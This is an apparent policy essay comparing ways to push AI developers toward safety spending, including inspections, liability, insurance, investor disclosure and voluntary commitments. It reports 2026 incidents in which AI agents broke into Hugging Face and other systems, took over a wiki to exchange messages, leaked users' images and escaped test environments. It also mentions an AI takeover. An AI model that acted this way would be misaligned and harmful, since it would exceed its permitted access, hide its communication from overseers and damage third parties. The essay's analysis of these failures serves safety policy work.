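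*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the accord's deadlines. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains the Great American AI Act, which would enforce its requirements with civil penalties and court orders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

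Inspections reduced injuries in other industries when inspectors could search a workplace and compare it with written standards. The state laws provide few of those conditions, because each developer writes its own framework. Publishing the frameworks still helps, because outsiders can check whether a company meets its own standards, and BP's refineries often didn't meet theirs. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OSHA's inspections work even though its fines are also very small, but those inspections often led firms to fix problems that were costing them money. A developer that prevents an unlikely catastrophe may never see any saving.

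Audits are closer to inspection, but their value depends on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. The six companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, so they could pick lenient ones, as shipowners can when they choose who surveys their ships. In the chemical industry, compulsory certification by outside auditors had no detectable effect on accidents. By contrast, when inspectors give a nuclear plant a poor grade, its owner pays higher insurance premiums, and a regulator with the power to close the plant may step in.

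The MONITOR Act would give the government a similar power over new models, though a model can also cause harm while the developer is testing it before release. The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see such problems, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Either approach needs standards that inspectors can apply. New technology may have no accepted good practice, as is sometimes the case in Britain, and nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will cause a disaster.

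### Lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on liability to make AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers liable for what they build, and that former White House AI adviser David Sacks also prefers existing liability law to new rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI companies.

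Existing law may not give developers much reason to fear liability. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human. Courts also have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that uses the model (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

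One of several bills on AI liability, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. It would also make the businesses that operate agents liable, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

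Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Strict liability suits AI better than negligence does, at least in theory, because a court would not have to decide how much care was enough when even experts disagree about which precautions work. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, makes a similar argument for its model bill on catastrophic harm, pointing out that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has the evidence.

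The rule for dividing damages between developers and users matters most when the user is small. Suppose a firm worth $5 million runs an agent that does $100 million of damage, and a court finds the firm and the model's developer equally responsible. If each is liable only for its own share, the developer pays $50 million, the firm pays the $5 million it has, and the victims lose $45 million. If the victims can collect all the damages from either party, the developer pays $95 million. The developer therefore has almost twice as much reason to prevent the damage under the second rule.

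Developers may try to avoid this through contracts, which the institute says they already use to pass responsibility to smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix a model. Oil companies' sales of old wells to small operators had a similar effect. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel such contract terms and let victims recover the full amount from any responsible company. The proposed AI LEAD Act would make businesses that use an AI system liable if they had substantially modified or deliberately misused it, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website.

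Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses giving companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would probably reduce safety spending if the audits were weak, because companies would lose a reason to be careful and face no firm requirement in its place.

The first large test of liability may be California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Eight states had already sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles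 as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). That case uses consumer protection law, so it may be a poor guide to liability for accidents.

Liability suits computer break-ins fairly well, because the victims are often companies that can afford lawyers, and investigators can trace an attack to its source. Liability would be harder to establish if a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, because the developer's contribution to the harm would be uncertain. Even where conditions favor liability, research on other industries has rarely shown that lawsuits prevent accidents, so the effect on developers' safety spending could be small.

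### Could a developer pay?

Anthropic is rich compared with most firms that run hazardous plants. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. The money on hand would cover any loss an AI system has caused so far, but not the catastrophes that worry regulators.

| Loss | Illustration | Share that $131 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | High estimate for the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | All |
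| $200 billion | The Fukushima nuclear disaster | 66% |
| $700 billion | The Chernobyl nuclear disaster, on one estimate | 19% |
| $9 trillion | A pandemic that killed a million people, at $9 million per death | 1.5% |

The Binance and Chernobyl figures come from a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), which calls the Binance theft arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The figures are rough, but errors of a factor of two would not change the pattern.

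If an accident did a few billion dollars of harm, Anthropic could have to pay for all of it. For the pandemic, its expected payment would be the same as for an accident that did $131 billion of harm. On the curve used for the refinery, a firm that bore 1.5 percent of the harm would accept about 69 times the socially optimal risk. The real curve for AI is unknown, so only the direction of this effect applies to AI, not its size.

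Victims might recover much less than $131 billion, because Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, about six times its cash, and suppliers could compete with victims for whatever remained after a bankruptcy. But the owners would also lose their shares' value, which gives them a further reason to avoid a disaster. Anthropic's finances are also unusual. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so it depends on investors' money to pay large claims as well as its other expenses.

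Requiring bonds made Texas oil producers cleaner, partly by driving out those least able to pay. A similar requirement might work for small AI developers and for businesses that run powerful agents, but no bond market could guarantee trillions of dollars. The requirement would also favour the largest developers, who may be building the most dangerous models.

### Caps and insurance

Trout's proposal copies the main features of nuclear liability. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, its developer alone would be liable, however careful it had been, but only up to a cap. The developer would also have to carry insurance. Making only the developer liable would end disputes between developers and users over blame, but it would give users less reason to be careful, as seems to have happened with aircraft owners when they could sue manufacturers.

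With so few companies, sharing the cost of accidents would leave more of it with the one at fault. If six developers split every claim above their own insurance equally, the developer at fault would pay about 17 percent, compared with 1 percent for the owner of a single nuclear reactor. Each developer would also have a strong reason to watch the other five, which might be useful in an industry whose companies rarely let competitors see their work. But the developer at fault would still escape most of the cost.

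The liability insurance available would be too small to change the incentives of a developer like Anthropic much. Private insurers sell at most $500 million of cover for a nuclear reactor, and Anthropic has about 260 times that much cash. A policy of that size could matter to a small company.

Insurers would also find it difficult to price the risk, because they have no facts about models as informative as the age and material of a fuel tank, and models change too quickly for a useful record of claims to build up. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance can regulate AI safety, partly because of its disappointing record on cyberattacks. The single compulsory insurer that Trout favours might do better, but nobody has tested one outside the nuclear industry.

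Insurers are moving away from covering AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four ways for the government to help build a strong market for AI insurance. Allen's main concern is that companies without cover will be slower to adopt AI. A subsidised market designed to speed adoption could make developers less careful if it charged safe and unsafe companies the same price.

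### Customers and investors

Most of the harm in the 2026 incidents fell on people and organisations that were not the developers' customers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages and broke into a private Australian government health portal. In one case, agents harmed OpenAI's own customers by leaking 53 ChatGPT users' images.

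It is unclear whether OpenAI lost customers because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The break-in happened in the first month of that quarter, so it did not stop sales from growing, but it may have slowed them. Fortune (2026) later reported, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, that revenue was roughly flat in October and November, which competition could explain as easily as the attack could. The lawsuit by California may cost the company more than any lost sales.

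Customers who cared about safety would also have had trouble choosing a safer company. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Ratings could help customers choose, but it is not clear that xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral lost any business because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave them failing grades. Airline passengers seldom choose by safety record even though they risk their own lives, so people who use a chatbot at work seem unlikely to be more careful on behalf of strangers.

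Investors might respond more. Injuries fell at American mines after listed owners had to report safety violations to their shareholders, and Anthropic has applied to list its shares. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Its seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders who disliked the company's safety record could sell their shares but couldn't replace its managers.

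The same arrangement may protect safety spending from shareholders who want higher profits, which matters because injuries are more common at firms that only just meet analysts' forecasts. But in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race to lead in AI may be incompatible with safety. If investors mainly reward the company with the most capable model, a stock market listing could reduce safety spending.

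### Voluntary commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development in some circumstances whatever its competitors did. According to the blog post on its draft share listing, the company's policy is that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible to achieve unless the industry acts collectively. Anthropic also says it will publish risk reports every three to six months and allow some outside review of them.

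Suppose five developers each create a fifth of the total risk, and one halves its share. Total risk falls by 10 percent, or by less if customers move to a less careful rival. The careful developer pays the whole cost of the improvement, while everyone shares the benefit. Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's share listing documents, concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators inside its offices but will not slow development unless its competitors slow down too. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research.

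Critics think Anthropic has made itself less trustworthy. On 18 November, more than a thousand people began signing a Center for AI Safety statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Earlier, *What could be more topical on the EAF* argued that Anthropic had never explained how it would decide to halt development, and that the need to raise money and compete influenced its choices more than its formal safety commitments.

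Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poor record in other industries. This supports the argument that a promise made by only one company was always likely to be abandoned when it became expensive, but it is also a reason to distrust the promises that replaced it. The nuclear industry's programme seems to have lasted because every reactor owner joined and poor performers faced penalties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken by itself.

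Companies can also spend to influence the rules. A political group called Leading the Future raised more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and Hashim and Irwin say its aim was to discourage regulation. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill wasn't clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A mild law, like a voluntary programme, can make a stricter law seem unnecessary.

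### Ranking the pressures

The table ranks each pressure from 1 (best) to 7 by the strength of the evidence from other industries and by how well the conditions it depends on hold for AI developers now. The ranks are judgments, and the last column shows which step is inferred.

| Pressure | Evidence | Fit | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspections with penalties | 1 | 2 | Inspectors who reduce everyday injuries could also find dangerous faults in AI models |
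| Making firms prove they can pay | 2 | 3 | A rule that reduced oil pollution would work for rare accidents |
| Premiums based on each firm's risk | 3 | 6 | Insurers could learn which developers are careful |
| Disclosure to investors | 4 | 4 | Shareholders would care about harm to outsiders |
| Lawsuits | 5 | 1 | Courts would hold developers responsible, and managers would respond |
| Voluntary programmes | 6 | 5 | Competitors would join and accept penalties |
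| Loss of customers | 7 | 7 | Customers would leave over harm to other people |

Lawsuits are well suited to AI because recent incidents have had identifiable victims and developers who could afford to pay, but the evidence that lawsuits change firms' behaviour is weak. The evidence for inspections is the strongest, though nearly all of it concerns everyday injuries. An inspector's report could also help a court decide whether a developer had been careful. The table omits caps on liability because they reduce pressure and nobody has measured by how much.

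### Would more spending buy more safety?

A pressure could raise spending and still achieve little if developers don't know how to make models safe. The table shows the level of spending that would be best for society if precautions at the imaginary refinery worked less well than in the earlier examples.

| Spending needed to cut the chance by 63 percent | Best yearly spending | Yearly chance of disaster |
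|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $13.9 million | 0.5% |
| $20 million | $13.9 million | 1.0% |
| $30 million | $8.6 million | 1.5% |
| $40 million | Nothing | 2.0% |

When precautions are half as effective, the refinery should spend the same amount but would have twice the risk. When they are a quarter as effective, it isn't worth spending anything on them, and the owner would have to decide whether to run the plant at all.

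AI developers can also spend on research that makes later precautions more effective. Competitors can use any published methods, so no single developer captures the full benefit, and liability may not encourage enough of this research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between safety research, capabilities research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same change cuts it to 14 percent. Also taking compute from capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

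Sceptics doubt the model's assumption that safety compute produces useful knowledge. If safety progress depends more on time than on compute, slowing development would help more than adding safety compute. Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, but they think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

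This uncertainty makes it hard to set a target. In the forum post, ptd suggests that developers should devote 25 percent of their compute to safety once models reach a certain capability, because safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's construction costs. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but nobody can predict the effect of quadrupling Anthropic's safety compute as confidently as reactor builders can predict what a containment building will do.

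Some precautions don't depend on new science. Classifiers already block most attempts at misuse in Anthropic's tests. Better isolation and closer monitoring might have prevented several of the 2026 incidents, which began when models escaped from test environments and reached the open internet. Regulators could require these measures now, as they require flares at refineries, while research continues on problems that more spending can't yet solve.
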